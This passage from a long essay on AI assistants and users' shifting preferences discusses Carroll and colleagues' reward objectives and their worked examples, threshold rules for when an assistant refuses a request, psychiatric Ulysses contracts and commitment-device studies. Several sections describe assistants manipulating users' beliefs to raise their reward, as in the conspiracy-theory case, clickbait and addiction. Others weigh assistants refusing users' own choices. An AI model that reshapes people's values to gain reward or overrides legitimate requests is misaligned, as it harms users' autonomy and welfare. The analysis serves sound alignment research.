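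The Dynamic Reward MDP drops this assumption. It has five parts, ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩. S is the set of states and A is the set of actions, as before. Each θ (theta) in the set Θ is a condition the person might be in, including any beliefs, preferences and emotions that affect their judgement. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, so two selves can score the same step differently. The transition function becomes

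T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

which is the probability that an action changes the situation from s to s′ and the person from θ to θ′. Because θ′ can depend on a, the assistant's actions can change how the person will judge its later actions. For Alice, s could record whether dinner is on its way, and θ whether she is worried about her health. Soothing her changes θ.

Carroll and colleagues call a case "normatively ambiguous" if no policy is best according to every θ the person could reach. Someone then has to choose which selves' scores count. Treating θ as part of the state and using a single reward function doesn't avoid this choice, because that function would still have to score each step from some self's point of view.

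### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to choose. In the table, θ₀ is the person at the start, θ_t the person at step t, and θ_H the person at the end.

| Objective | Whose scores count | Nearest view |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | At each step, the self at that step (θ_t) | Follow the current request |
| Myopic reward | The same, but the assistant ignores all later steps | Follow the current request without looking ahead |
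| Constrained real-time reward | The same as real-time reward, but the assistant must leave the person to develop as they would have without it | Follow the current request without influencing the user |
| Initial reward | The first self (θ₀), for every step | Hold the user to the earlier plan |
| Final reward | The last self (θ_H), for every step | Trust hindsight |
| Natural shifts reward | At each step, the selves the person might have had without the assistant, weighted by their probability | Weigh selves, but only those that would have arisen anyway |
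| Privileged reward | One chosen self (θ*), for every step | Serve long-term well-being as a "true" self would judge it |
| ParetoUD | Every reachable self, each comparing the result with inaction | Give every self a veto |

The long-run criterion is an example of privileged reward, because it scores every choice as the person would without present bias. None of the eight exactly matches Pettigrew's average, which combines the selves' judgments of a whole life.

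Real-time reward resembles obedience because it is based on the person's judgement at each moment. But an assistant that maximises it can plan ahead to change the self that will be judging later, while an assistant that only carries out requests does not. Carroll and colleagues compare real-time reward to training recommender systems to maximise clicks over time. They compare final reward to the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings, because people rate an answer after it has had a chance to persuade them.

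### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. At first, Bob wants the system never to show him any, even if he later becomes a conspiracy theorist. But if the system shows them to him, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants to keep seeing them. If it stops, he returns to his original views.

The original Bob gives each act of influence −100 and each step of inaction +10, while the influenced Bob gives them +100 and −100 respectively. The running totals under real-time reward are as follows.

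| Total after | Always do nothing | Always show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 10 | −100 |
| 2 steps | 20 | 0 |
| 3 steps | 30 | 100 |
| 4 steps | 40 | 200 |

Only the first act of influence scores −100, because the influenced Bob is the judge by the second step. From the third step on, influence is advantageous. The original Bob's objection is counted once and then outweighed by the judgments of a self that exists only because the system overrode that objection.

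Pettigrew's average does not protect Bob from influence if every step has equal weight. Over three steps, the original Bob would score constant influence at −300, and the influenced Bob would score it at +300. One of the three selves is the original Bob and two are influenced, so the average is +100, against +30 for doing nothing. These are the same totals as under real-time reward. The average would favour leaving Bob as he was only if his first self had more than 45 per cent of the weight, however many steps followed.

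In a later paper on nudges, which steer people's choices without removing options, Pettigrew discusses a related worry of L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein. They question whether people's later approval is enough to make a nudge legitimate, since the nudge may have led to an experience that changed their values. Pettigrew looks for a better test based on his weighted average, but Bob's case shows that the result would depend heavily on the weight given to the self before the nudge.

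Initial reward gives the right answer for Bob if he starts as his original self. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, the system will keep him that way. If he returns to his original views, it will ignore his wishes and influence him again. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in".

They then apply the same numbers to a different story. Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news on her couch, and her AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she rates being nudged −100 and being left alone +10. Once energised, she rates being nudged +100 and being left alone −100. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana but would not want the system to convert Bob. No formula that uses only the numbers can distinguish the two cases, so the designer has to know what kind of influence is involved and judge whether it is acceptable.

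### The reluctant poet

Initial reward also fails in an example adapted from Parfit. Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He is not pursuing this ambition, but his assistant could motivate him to. If he becomes a poet, he will dislike the life.

An assistant that maximises initial reward encourages Derek to write and never stops, because it scores every later step by the preferences of the ambitious Derek at the start. In this case, serving his initial wish requires turning him into someone who no longer has it. The later Derek, who has to live as a poet, scores each of those steps at −10, for a total of −500 after fifty steps, but the assistant ignores his scores.

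Natural shifts reward does no better, because Derek would have stayed ambitious without the assistant and his ambitious selves would have wanted the poetry. Under final reward, the best policy is to keep him writing until the last step and then stop, so that an ambitious Derek looks back and approves.

An assistant that maximizes real-time reward leaves Derek alone, because his unhappiness as a poet counts against the plan. Real-time reward therefore protects Derek but fails Bob, while initial reward protects Bob but fails Derek. Privileged reward can handle both cases, but only if the designer picks the right self each time. Of the other seven objectives, only constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD leave both men alone, and under both the assistant does nothing.

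Optimising for initial reward might keep Alice on a diet that had made her miserable for months, while optimising for real-time reward might favour the assistant that soothes her.

### What a long horizon changes

Bob's case depends on its numbers, but Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result about real-time reward. Their theorem covers people with only two possible θs, where a particular action can irreversibly move the person from the first to the second. Suppose the changed person could give a higher long-run average score per step than the unchanged person could. Then, if the horizon is long enough, every policy that maximises real-time reward will change the person.

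This happens because changing someone loses points only once, while the gain continues. If the change loses 1,000 points and then brings one extra point per step, the gain makes up for the loss after 1,000 steps. A stronger objection from the original person makes this take longer but does not prevent it.

The theorem does not show that the change is bad, since it applies equally to a tutor who gets a bored student to enjoy mathematics. It also does not strictly cover Bob, who recovers if the system leaves him alone, though much the same reasoning applies to him.

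A shorter horizon keeps the assistant from gaining reward through slow changes, but some harmful influence raises reward immediately. Clickbait raises a user's score at once and damages their trust later, so only a system with a longer horizon will account for that damage. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. But a longer horizon could also create new ways to gain reward through influence, such as encouraging addiction.

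### Giving every self a veto

Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, is to act only if every self the person could become would consider the result at least as good as inaction. They call such a policy "unambiguously desirable", which is the UD in the name. In symbols, a policy π must satisfy

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ in Θ

where EU_θ is the expected total score according to θ, and π_noop is the policy of always doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, the assistant picks one that is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other passing policy is better for one self without being worse for another.

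This allows helpful influence if all the selves agree on it, and ensures that no self would have preferred the assistant to do nothing. But a single dissenting self can block any influence. The original Bob prefers inaction to any amount of influence, so the only policy allowed is to do nothing. The tired Diana blocks her trainer in the same way, even though the energised Diana would thank it.

Unanimous approval can also be misleading. In another example, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day, wants to drink two, and always falls one short of his target. The assistant can make him anxious about dehydration so that he aims for three and drinks two. All his possible selves prefer this to inaction, so ParetoUD recommends it. But Charlie scored his days at −1 before he was made anxious, and he scores them at −5 afterward. Each self compares the two outcomes by its own standards, so their agreement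 doesn't show whether it is better to be the anxious Charlie or the original one.

For Alice, the outcome depends largely on what counts as inaction. If it means not placing the order, her afternoon self can veto the burger, and the assistant enforces the plan. Carroll and colleagues intend inaction to mean that the system does not exist. Alice might then order from another app, so her midnight self could object to any refusal that left her worse off than that. They admit that inaction can be hard to define in practice.

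They also assume that the assistant knows every θ and how its actions would change the person. Real assistants would have to learn this, and even with better information, designers would still have to choose between a cautious assistant that often does nothing and one for which they decide what influence is acceptable. Carroll and colleagues are still fairly hopeful, because people help one another acceptably without a theory that settles such conflicts.

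### Preferences that keep developing

Two papers from 2026 focus more on how a person's preferences develop than on which preferences should take priority. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that people do not have a fixed set of preferences for an assistant to discover. They describe four layers: immediate wants, practical goals, long-term commitments tied to identity, and abstract values. All four change over time, partly through interaction with technology. Even asking people what they want can affect their answer, since people respond differently to the same medical treatment when they are told its survival rate rather than its death rate.

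Kanwal and Tran therefore want developers to govern how an assistant influences its users' preferences over the long term. They think those preferences should be coherent, well informed and free of manipulation as they develop, and that users should be able to endorse the way they develop on reflection. In Alice's case, the burger is an immediate want, the diet is a practical goal, and health may be one of her values. A developer following this approach would check months of conversations to see whether the assistant was helping her work out how much her health matters to her or wearing down her concern for it.

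This would catch the assistant that soothes Alice, but it gives no way to choose between two possible futures that both meet the standards. Alice could reflect carefully and either become a committed dieter or decide to enjoy her food. If the assistant's manner makes one of these outcomes more likely, somebody still has to decide whether that influence is acceptable.

In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Google DeepMind researchers Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) simulate a population in which everyone has a personal assistant, to study what happens if assistants hold on to an old picture of their users. Each user's values are a point in an abstract space, and so are the values that would best suit current conditions. These best-suited values drift over time and sometimes jump. Users move towards them by learning from experience, and they also influence their neighbours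 and change a little at random. Each assistant keeps a model of its user's values, updates it gradually, and pulls the user back towards it.

A simplified case shows why this can do harm. Suppose the best values move by 1 unit a month, and a user without an assistant closes a tenth of the gap each month. Ignoring random changes and neighbours, the user settles 10 units behind. Now add an assistant that each month moves its model of the user a tenth of the way towards the user's current values, and pulls the user a tenth of the way back towards the model. Under the simulation's rules, the user settles 20 units behind. If the assistant moves its model half of the way each month instead, the user settles only 12 units behind.

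Users in the simulation do worse the further their values are from the ones that suit their conditions, so anchoring users to their past values lowers their utility. Tomašev and colleagues conclude that a strong, fixed pull toward past values can trap people in outdated ones, and that assistants should adapt as circumstances change. Their model also allows for what they call "trust traps", in which users may keep relying heavily on an assistant because its picture of them is accurate, even though neither they nor the assistant has kept up with changing conditions. A provider that saw only heavy use would not notice the problem.

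The result depends on the assumption that the best values are the ones that suit current conditions. Tomašev and colleagues say they are not making an ethical claim, and that resisting social change is sometimes morally necessary. The simulation also doesn't include anything like a midnight craving, when a user briefly wants something they will regret. It is more relevant to a case where an assistant keeps encouraging Alice to diet after her doctor has told her she no longer needs to.

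## Telling a lapse from a change of mind

If an assistant is meant to refuse Alice's request to drop her diet during a lapse but accept it after a change of mind, it has to tell the two apart, and the request alone does not show which it is. An assistant that always follows her current request does not need to know why she is making it.

### Three explanations for one order

Suppose a burger gives Alice 2 units of pleasure immediately and 3 units of harm later, like the candy in Laibson's example. In the afternoon she plans not to have one, but at midnight she orders one. There are at least three possible explanations for the change.

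- **Present bias.** Her values have not changed, but her β is 0.5. At midnight the burger is worth 2 − 0.5 × 3 = +0.5 to her.
- **New values.** She has no present bias, but since the afternoon she has come to care half as much about the harm. The burger is worth 2 − 1.5 = +0.5.
- **Varying patience.** She has no present bias and no new values, but her concern for the future differs from night to night. On six nights in ten she gives the harm its full weight, and on the other four she gives it half. Tonight is one of the four, so the burger is again worth +0.5.

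The burger is worth the same to her in all three cases, so even a precise measure of how much she wants it would not help tell them apart.

The third and least familiar explanation is that a person's patience varies at random. Chatterjee and Garrett (2026) model borrowers like this in *Competitive Credit and Present Bias*. These borrowers are consistent over time, because they decide in advance what to do at each level of patience and then do it, but they can still show the reversals economists usually attribute to present bias. In one example, a person chooses between 50 units of satisfaction now and 100 one period later. Three times out of four their discount factor is 0.4, so the later reward is worth only 40 and they take the 50. Otherwise the factor is 0.9 and they wait. When both rewards are still in the future, the person does not know how patient they will be and uses the average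 factor, 0.525. The later reward is then worth 52.5 against 50, so they always plan to wait, but three times out of four they take the 50 when the time comes.

The two explanations can lead to opposite advice. Paul Heidhues and Botond Kőszegi used present bias to explain loans that offer good terms for early repayment and penalise people who repay later. They concluded that borrowers borrow too much and repay too late, judged by the preferences they would have without the bias. Chatterjee and Garrett show that similar contracts can arise when borrowers are consistent over time, even if they predict their own patience correctly. They find that these borrowers often consume too late rather than too early. When the borrowers' predictions are correct, a regulator who faces the same constraints as the lenders cannot make the borrowers better off. Someone who saw only the contracts and the late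 repayments could not tell which advice to give.

### What the assistant could ask

Besides watching Alice, the assistant could ask her whether she wants to order the same burger now for next week, and whether she wants it to refuse if she asks for one then.

| Explanation | Orders tonight? | Orders now for next week? | Wants to be refused next week? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present bias that she foresees | Yes | No | Yes |
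| New values | Yes | Yes | No |
| Varying patience | Yes | No | No |

If Alice has present bias, next week's burger is worth −0.5 to her tonight, just as the candy was the day before. She expects to give in when the time comes, so she would like the assistant to refuse. If her values have changed, next week's burger is as attractive to her as tonight's.

With varying patience, she will on average give the harm 0.8 of its full weight, so a burger that she has to order now is worth 2 − 0.8 × 3 = −0.4. If she stays free to choose, she will eat it only on the four nights in ten when it is worth +0.5 to her, for an average of +0.2, compared with 0 for a refusal. (Discounting next week as a whole would shrink these figures but not change their signs.) So someone whose patience merely varies, and who knows it, has no reason to ask for a refusal. Alice's original instruction is some evidence that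 she expected a lapse, although her values may have changed since.

The questions do not always work. A naive Alice declines next week's burger and sees no need for a refusal because she thinks she will resist, so her answers match those of someone with varying patience. Alice may also say whatever will get her the burger, or sincerely mistake a craving for a change of mind. More than one explanation can also be true at once, as when someone has become less interested in dieting and is also tired and hungry.

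### Inferring biases and values together

Computer scientists face the same problem when they build systems to learn what people want by observing them. The usual method, inverse reinforcement learning, finds a reward function that would explain people's behaviour. It typically assumes that people choose well apart from random errors. If someone often gives in to the temptation to eat burgers, a system that made this assumption would infer that they value burgers highly, all things considered.

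Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman tried to correct this in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2016). They wrote a program that could explain choices by hyperbolic discounting or false beliefs as well as by preferences. In their main example, someone looking for a meal walks through a neighbourhood with a vegetarian café and two branches of a doughnut shop, and ends up at the more distant branch, which is on the way to the café. Someone who had wanted a doughnut from the start would have gone to the nearer branch, so this person probably set out for the café and gave in on the way. Another person takes a longer route to the café that avoids the doughnut shops, which suggests that they foresaw the temptation. People shown such choices also explained them partly by temptation and mistaken beliefs.

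The program could draw these conclusions because its designers had told it which biases to look for. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. They describe behaviour as the product of a reward function R, which is what a person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into actions. An observer sees only the resulting policy π, where

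p(R) = π

For any reward function R, there is some planner p that produces exactly the behaviour observed. Alice might be a perfect planner who wants a diet every afternoon and a burger every midnight. She might be a perfectly bad planner who wants the opposite of everything she does. Or she might want nothing and act on fixed habits. All three descriptions predict everything she will ever do, so watching her for longer cannot rule any of them out.

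Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem either. Armstrong and Mindermann show that absurd explanations like these are about as simple as any explanation of the behaviour can be. The sensible one, in which Alice has ordinary human values and weaknesses, is probably more complicated. To reach it, an observer needs what they call normative assumptions, which no amount of observation can supply. Examples might be that people's choices reveal their values better when they are calm than when they are hungry, or that people who regret a choice are usually right to regret it.

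People share many such assumptions, which is why a friend can often tell that Alice is having a lapse. But views about whom the assistant should serve differ on these assumptions. Designers who build in the first one side with the planner before the assistant has looked at any evidence. Asking Alice does not avoid the difficulty, because what she says is also behaviour. Her answers about next week help only if the assistant assumes that she is mostly honest and knows herself fairly well.

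Later work has not removed the need for assumptions. In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues used simulated decision-makers to test whether a system could learn people's biases from data instead of being told about them. Learning the bias could work better than assuming the wrong one, but the learning method was so approximate that it lost more accuracy than it gained. In 2024, Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate extended the theory to people who do not discount exponentially, including hyperbolic discounters. They proved that, in general, a system cannot infer enough about such people's rewards from their behaviour to identify the best policy for them.

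### A threshold for refusing

An assistant that cannot be certain can still estimate how likely a lapse is and compare the costs of its two possible mistakes. Let H be the harm of yielding to a lapse, C the harm of refusing a genuine change of mind, and P the probability that the request is a lapse. If the assistant yields, the expected harm is P × H. If it refuses, the expected harm is (1 − P) × C. Refusing is better when

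P > C / (C + H)

Suppose, for illustration, that an unwanted burger does Alice 2 units of harm and a wrongful refusal does her 6, because it frustrates a considered decision and makes her argue with the assistant. The assistant should then refuse only if the probability of a lapse is above 6 / (6 + 2) = 0.75. If 60 per cent of override requests like hers are lapses and the assistant knows nothing else, it should place the order.

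However, the assistant can use the time of the request. Suppose 80 per cent of lapses come late at night, but only 30 per cent of changes of mind do. Out of 100 override requests, 60 are lapses, 48 of them late at night, and 40 are changes of mind, 12 of them late at night. The probability that a late-night request is a lapse is therefore 48 / (48 + 12) = 0.8, which is just above the threshold, so the assistant should refuse.

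Small changes to the example can reverse this answer.

| Change to the example | Probability of a lapse | Threshold | Better response |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.75 | Refuse |
| The request comes during the day | 0.30 | 0.75 | Place the order |
| Only half of override requests are lapses | 0.73 | 0.75 | Place the order |
| Alice works nights, so the hour reveals nothing | 0.60 | 0.75 | Place the order |
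| A wrongful refusal costs 10 | 0.80 | 0.83 | Place the order |
| Yielding to a lapse costs 6 | 0.80 | 0.50 | Refuse |

The rule also leaves out the harm from refusing a lapse, since Alice still goes hungry and may resent the assistant. If that harm is 1 unit, a correct refusal benefits her by only 1 unit instead of 2. The threshold rises to 6 / (6 + 1), or about 0.86, so the assistant should place the order after all.

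Her explanation counts as evidence too. Suppose she says that her doctor has told her to stop dieting, and that people say this in 5 per cent of lapses but 40 per cent of changes of mind. The probability of a lapse falls from 0.8 to about 0.33. But if users learn that mentioning a doctor gets them the burger, they will mention one during lapses as well. Once the explanation is equally common in both cases, it is no longer evidence either way, and the probability returns to 0.8.

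The base rate, here 60 per cent, is hard to find out. The assistant could ask Alice each morning whether she regrets last night's order, but when it has refused an order, nobody finds out whether she would have regretted the meal. If it refuses every late-night request, it stops learning about the requests that matter most. Asking in the morning also favours the planner, much as bedtime favoured the boy in Schelling's example who resolved to sleep with too few blankets.

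Someone also has to choose H and C, which raises the same problem as choosing the weights for Alice's selves. The rule treats all lapses alike, so a designer still needs something like Parfit's distinction between clouded judgement and new ideals to define what the assistant is estimating. Where waiting does little harm, the assistant could delay Alice's order instead of deciding whether she has lapsed or changed her mind.

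### Self-binding directives in psychiatry

Psychiatrists also have to tell lapses from changes of mind, with much higher stakes, and some countries have formal procedures for doing so. In a self-binding directive, or Ulysses contract, someone with an episodic mental illness asks in advance for treatment during a future episode, even if they refuse it then. Most discussion of these directives concerns bipolar disorder, in which people have periods of mania, depression or both and are often well in between.

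*Fluctuating capacity and advance decision-making in Bipolar Affective Disorder* (Gergel and Owen, 2015) describes a former electrician, P, who has had about twenty hospital admissions. During one manic episode, other people took his car and everything in his flat, including the bed. When he is well, he wants doctors to detain him as soon as an episode begins, though he hates being detained. But early in an episode he resists treatment and seems in control, so doctors usually wait until he is much worse. P has therefore listed his early signs, which include fast speech, irritability, "bible-bashing", going travelling and talking about philosophical questions.

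Many people do all these things when they are well. They are evidence of illness in P because he knows from experience that they come before his manic episodes. Under the threshold rule, he is telling his doctors which observations are much more common in his lapses than in his changes of mind.

The doctors are also looking for impaired decision-making capacity, which is more specific than a lapse. Capacity is a person's ability to make a particular decision, which includes understanding the relevant information and applying it to their own situation. Gergel and Owen cite a study in which 97 per cent of patients admitted to a psychiatric ward with mania had impaired capacity to decide about treatment. If 97 per cent of treatment refusals came from impaired judgement, the threshold rule would favour overriding them even if a wrongful override were thirty times as harmful as wrongly leaving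 someone untreated. But those patients were already ill enough to be admitted, and P wants doctors to act earlier, when his capacity is harder to judge.

#### The procedure in Dutch law

The Netherlands has had legal provisions for these directives since 2008 and updated them in 2020 (van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues, 2023, *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*). *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making* (Gloeckler, Scholten and Biller-Andorno, 2025) compares the Dutch rules with those of Switzerland and Germany.

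To write a Dutch directive, the patient must have decision-making capacity, which someone has to assess at the time. The document must state when compulsory treatment should begin and how long it may last, what care the patient wants, how long the directive stays valid and whom to contact. An ordinary Dutch advance directive, such as one refusing a blood transfusion, needs no capacity assessment and has no required contents.

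The directive does not allow a clinician to start treating a patient who objects. Fivoor, a Dutch care provider, sets out the steps in its *factsheet zelfverbindingsverklaring*. The clinician in charge reports to the medical director that compulsory care is needed and prepares an application based on the directive. An independent psychiatrist receives the directive and writes a medical statement. The public prosecutor then applies to a court, which rules within three working days of receiving the application.

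Besides checking that the patient signed, a judge who authorises compulsory care must find that the patient has a mental disorder, that it creates a risk of harm, and that the proposed care is proportionate and a last resort, according to *Autonomy and compulsory care in the Netherlands*.

Treatment under the directive can last no longer than the patient agreed, and the directive expires after the period it states. The patient can change or revoke it earlier, but only under the conditions that applied when they wrote it. Someone who has lost capacity therefore cannot cancel the directive by objecting to it. This is a legal answer to the paradox of self-release, because patients can release themselves only when they are as capable as they were when they made the commitment.

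German law makes the opposite choice for a different document, the advance directive refusing psychiatric treatment, which people can revoke without any formalities. Gloeckler and colleagues think this makes sense because refusing treatment can be very risky, while changing one's mind and accepting it carries relatively little risk. How hard it should be to withdraw a plan depends on what happens if the withdrawal is a mistake.

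The Dutch safeguards can make directives less useful. Gergel and Owen reported that under the earlier law, the procedures were so extensive and complex that people hardly used the directives. If a court takes too long to authorise treatment, the episode may already have caused harm.

#### What people with bipolar disorder think

Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, analysed a survey that the charity Bipolar UK sent to its mailing list in 2017. The survey asked whether it was a good idea for people to be able to state that their care plan should be respected even if they no longer agreed with it during an episode. Of the 932 respondents who reported a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, 77 per cent said yes, 10 per cent said no, and almost all the rest were undecided.

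The researchers then studied the 565 people who had explained their answers clearly enough to analyse. Of these, 82 per cent were in favour, and 89 per cent of supporters cited distorted thinking during illness as a reason. Many described a distinct shift, as if they became another person. Far fewer mentioned practical benefits such as getting treatment sooner. Supporters mostly argued that their later self would be unable to decide properly, rather than that their earlier self had a better plan.

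Of the 65 opponents who gave reasons, about half had practical worries, such as changing their minds while well and forgetting to update the document. Two fifths thought their judgement during illness was still valid. One wrote that mania made them happy and productive, and expected no psychiatrist to believe it. This person's refusal of treatment during mania might express a lasting preference, and a doctor who treated it as a symptom would then be making the mistake that C measures.

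The survey supports offering people the choice, but it is weaker evidence of how many would want it. Only 5.6 per cent of the mailing list responded, and people interested in advance planning were probably more likely to do so. Respondents were mostly white British, female and well educated. The question began with a statement that some people thought the idea was good, and it did not mention compulsory treatment. Most respondents were presumably well when they answered, so the survey has the bias that Schelling found in writing about self-control. Experience of detention does not seem to have put people off. Among those who gave reasons, 36 per cent of supporters had been detained, compared with 25 per cent of opponents.

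#### The arguments and the two kinds of directive

Stephenson, Gieselmann and colleagues (2023), in *Self-binding directives in psychiatric practice*, reviewed 50 academic articles on these directives. The most common argument in favour, mentioned in 38 articles, was that directives promote patients' autonomy. The most common argument against, mentioned in 26, was that they reduce it. The next most common objections were practical difficulties (21 articles), the difficulty of assessing capacity (18) and problems of personal identity (18). The reviewers counted every reason an article mentioned, whether or not the article endorsed it, so the counts show how often scholars discuss an argument, not how good it is. Only seven of the articles included empirical evidence.

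The reviewers suggest that the two sides mean different things by autonomy. Overriding a refusal reduces a person's freedom to do what they want at that moment, but may help them live by their long-term plans. Patients considering a directive have to decide which matters more to them, as Alice does when she asks the assistant to refuse her.

A capacity-sensitive directive applies only when the patient has lost decision-making capacity, while a capacity-insensitive one also overrides refusals by patients who still have it. The reviewers recommend pilot schemes for capacity-sensitive directives, which they think answer, or at least weaken, the objections that directives are paternalistic and put past wishes above present ones. If patients can no longer decide for themselves, following their earlier instructions does not override a competent choice.

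Other writers mean the second kind. According to *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder*, these contracts usually apply when the patient is probably still legally competent, for example when someone with an addiction wants to give in to a craving.

#### A directive in use

*Ulysses looks back*, by Stephenson, Scholten and colleagues (2026), is the first case report on a patient's experience of using such a directive. Jessica, an Englishwoman in her fifties with bipolar disorder, wanted early treatment because past manic episodes had damaged her career and relationships. These directives are not binding under English law, so hers could only inform the professionals who assessed her.

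At the first meeting to complete the document, Jessica still had basic capacity, but the people helping her noticed that she was depressed and struggled to imagine getting better, so they postponed the work until she recovered. The finished document described how she behaves when manic, recorded that she had been depressed and was now thinking more clearly, and included a psychiatrist's assessment of her capacity.

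When Jessica relapsed, she accepted the document at first. As her mania worsened, she told staff to disregard it because she had written it while depressed. That was a good reason to doubt the document, and it was partly true. The professionals using the document could check her claim against the record of her recovery. They detained her, and almost a year later she told researchers that the professionals had been right to follow it.

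Her later approval is better evidence than gratitude alone, because it matches what she had asked for beforehand. But this is a single case, which the researchers chose partly because it illustrated self-binding clearly. The case also shows how easily a directive can go unused. At least 13 health professionals dealt with Jessica on her way to hospital, and only two referred to her directive when planning her treatment. Both had worked in a team with members of the research project.

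### What carries over to an assistant

An assistant would not have the last of these problems, because it can look up Alice's plan every time she orders. It could also borrow several features of the directives. When Alice makes the plan, it could ask her what a lapse usually looks like for her and what would count as a good reason to stop. It could record why she is making the plan and how she feels, since she might be acting out of shame after a large meal. The plan could have an expiry date, and Alice could be free to cancel it whenever she is in roughly the same state as when she made it, such as on another calm afternoon.

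An assistant cannot assess capacity the way a clinician can. Jessica's directive took effect because doctors who met her judged that mania had impaired her ability to decide. A clinician can talk with a patient at length, ask the family and compare their accounts. An assistant mostly has Alice's messages, the time and perhaps some data from her phone or watch. Gergel and Owen also warn that people with mania can reason well and still lack capacity, because they do not see that the facts apply to them. An assistant that judged Alice by how coherently she wrote could miss this.

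A better assessment of Alice's capacity would not help the assistant justify a refusal, because she would pass it even when tired and hungry. A capacity-sensitive directive, which applies only when a person has lost capacity, would therefore leave her free to order. Scholars find this kind of directive easiest to defend, but only a capacity-insensitive one would support refusing her, and it faces the objections about paternalism and past wishes in full. The support for directives among people with bipolar disorder does not apply to Alice either, since it rests largely on a loss of judgement that she has not suffered. The comparison is closer for a user who asks an assistant to block gambling during manic episodes, or to ignore instructions the user sends while drunk.

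Declining to place an order is much less serious than detaining someone, but that alone doesn't mean it needs less justification. The harm of yielding is also smaller, and the threshold depends only on the ratio of C to H. If both fall to a hundredth of their former size, the assistant needs to be just as sure as before. However, the diagnosis is worth less effort when the stakes are lower. The documents in the English project took clinicians and facilitators almost two hours on average to prepare, which is reasonable if it prevents a ruinous episode but far too long for a burger order. An assistant will therefore usually have to decide on weaker evidence.

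The Dutch procedure also divides the work among three people. The patient's clinician asks for treatment, an independent psychiatrist examines the patient, and a judge decides. An assistant that judged Alice's state and then refused her would do all three jobs itself.

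## Whether commitment devices help the people who use them

Even if an assistant could reliably tell Alice's lapses from her changes of mind, it would need reason to think that refusing her does her good. Economists have tested commitment devices with bank accounts, deadlines, gym contracts and phone apps. In the better experiments, researchers offer a device to a randomly chosen part of a group, then compare everyone who got the offer with everyone who did not. Looking only at the people who accept would overstate the device's benefit, because they are probably already keener to change.

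### Locked savings and smoking deposits

Ashraf, Karlan and Yin's *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006) surveyed 1,777 current and former customers of a rural bank in the Philippines. The bank then offered 710 of them an account that locked their money until a date or an amount they chose. It paid the same 4 per cent interest as an ordinary account, so its only advantage was the lock. Anyone who wanted the money early had to prove a medical emergency, a death in the family or a move out of the area. Even so, 202 people (28 per cent) opened one.

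The survey had asked people to choose between hypothetical smaller sums sooner and larger sums later. Women whose answers showed the reversal typical of present bias were about 16 percentage points more likely to open the account, though the estimate was imprecise. Men showed no clear difference.

After a year, savings had grown by 411 pesos (about $8) more per person in the group selected for the offer of a locked account than in the control group. This difference was about 81 per cent of what people had saved at the start, but the margin of error was wide. A third group had received a visit from the bank encouraging them to save in their ordinary accounts. Average savings growth was not clearly higher in the offer group than in the visited group, but the offer made people 5.6 percentage points more likely to increase their savings at all. About half of those who opened a locked account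 never made a second deposit.

The customers who used the lock seem to have been content with it. By the end of the year, 110 accounts had reached their chosen date, and the owners of 109 rolled the money over instead of taking it out.

In *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (2010), Giné, Karlan and Zinman tested a harsher device at the same bank, with 2,000 smokers. Smokers who signed the contract paid money into an account for six months and then took a urine test for nicotine. They got the money back if they passed, and it went to charity if they failed. Of the 781 smokers who were offered the contract, 83 (11 per cent) signed. Their average deposit grew to 553 pesos, roughly what they would have spent on cigarettes in those six months.

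The test a year after the start was more telling, because nobody had money at stake by then and people had at most two days' warning. Between 9 and 15 per cent of the control group passed. The rate among smokers who had received the offer was 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points higher, a large improvement for a habit that is hard to break. The ranges depend on what one assumes about people who missed the test. However, 66 per cent of the people who signed failed the six-month test and forfeited their deposits. They had made seven deposits on average, against 21 for those who passed, so most had less to lose.

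It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the contract itself. In the largest round of recruitment, among people who took the test at one year, 24 per cent of those who had signed passed, compared with 18 per cent of those who had declined and 14 per cent of the control group. The overall pass rate was about 5 percentage points higher in the group offered the contract than in the control group, but so few people signed that their passes can account for at most 3 of those points. Giné and colleagues suggest that hearing about the contract may have been enough to make quitting seem more feasible. Some of the difference may also be due to chance.

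Students seem more willing to bind themselves. Giné and colleagues cite an experiment by Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch in which 37 of 51 business students chose binding deadlines for their coursework. Deadlines improved their performance, but the students did not always set the best ones.

### Penalties that people choose and then pay

A commitment device can fail because its user chooses too weak a penalty. In an experiment in the Philippines, the economist Anett John offered savers an account with fixed, regular instalments and let them choose the penalty for missing payments. *When Commitment Fails* reports that the offer led to a large average increase in bank savings, but that many savers defaulted and paid the penalty they had chosen.

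Suppose the person in the exercise example has a β of 0.5 but believes it is 0.7. They expect the session to feel like −6 + 0.7 × 8 = −0.4 on the day, so they think an immediate fine of 1 for staying at home will get them to the gym. When the day comes, the session feels like −2, and only a fine of more than 2 would be enough. They stay at home, pay the fine and end up worse off than they would have been without it.

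An average gain can therefore hide harm to some users. Alice might make the same mistake with a soft device. If she asks for a ten-minute wait before each late order and then places the order every time, she gets the same burger ten minutes later.

### Why few people buy commitment

In theory, people who know they have present bias should want to bind themselves, but few do. Laibson observes in *Why don't present-biased agents make commitments?* (2015) that very little commitment has reached the market without help from behavioural economists or their students.

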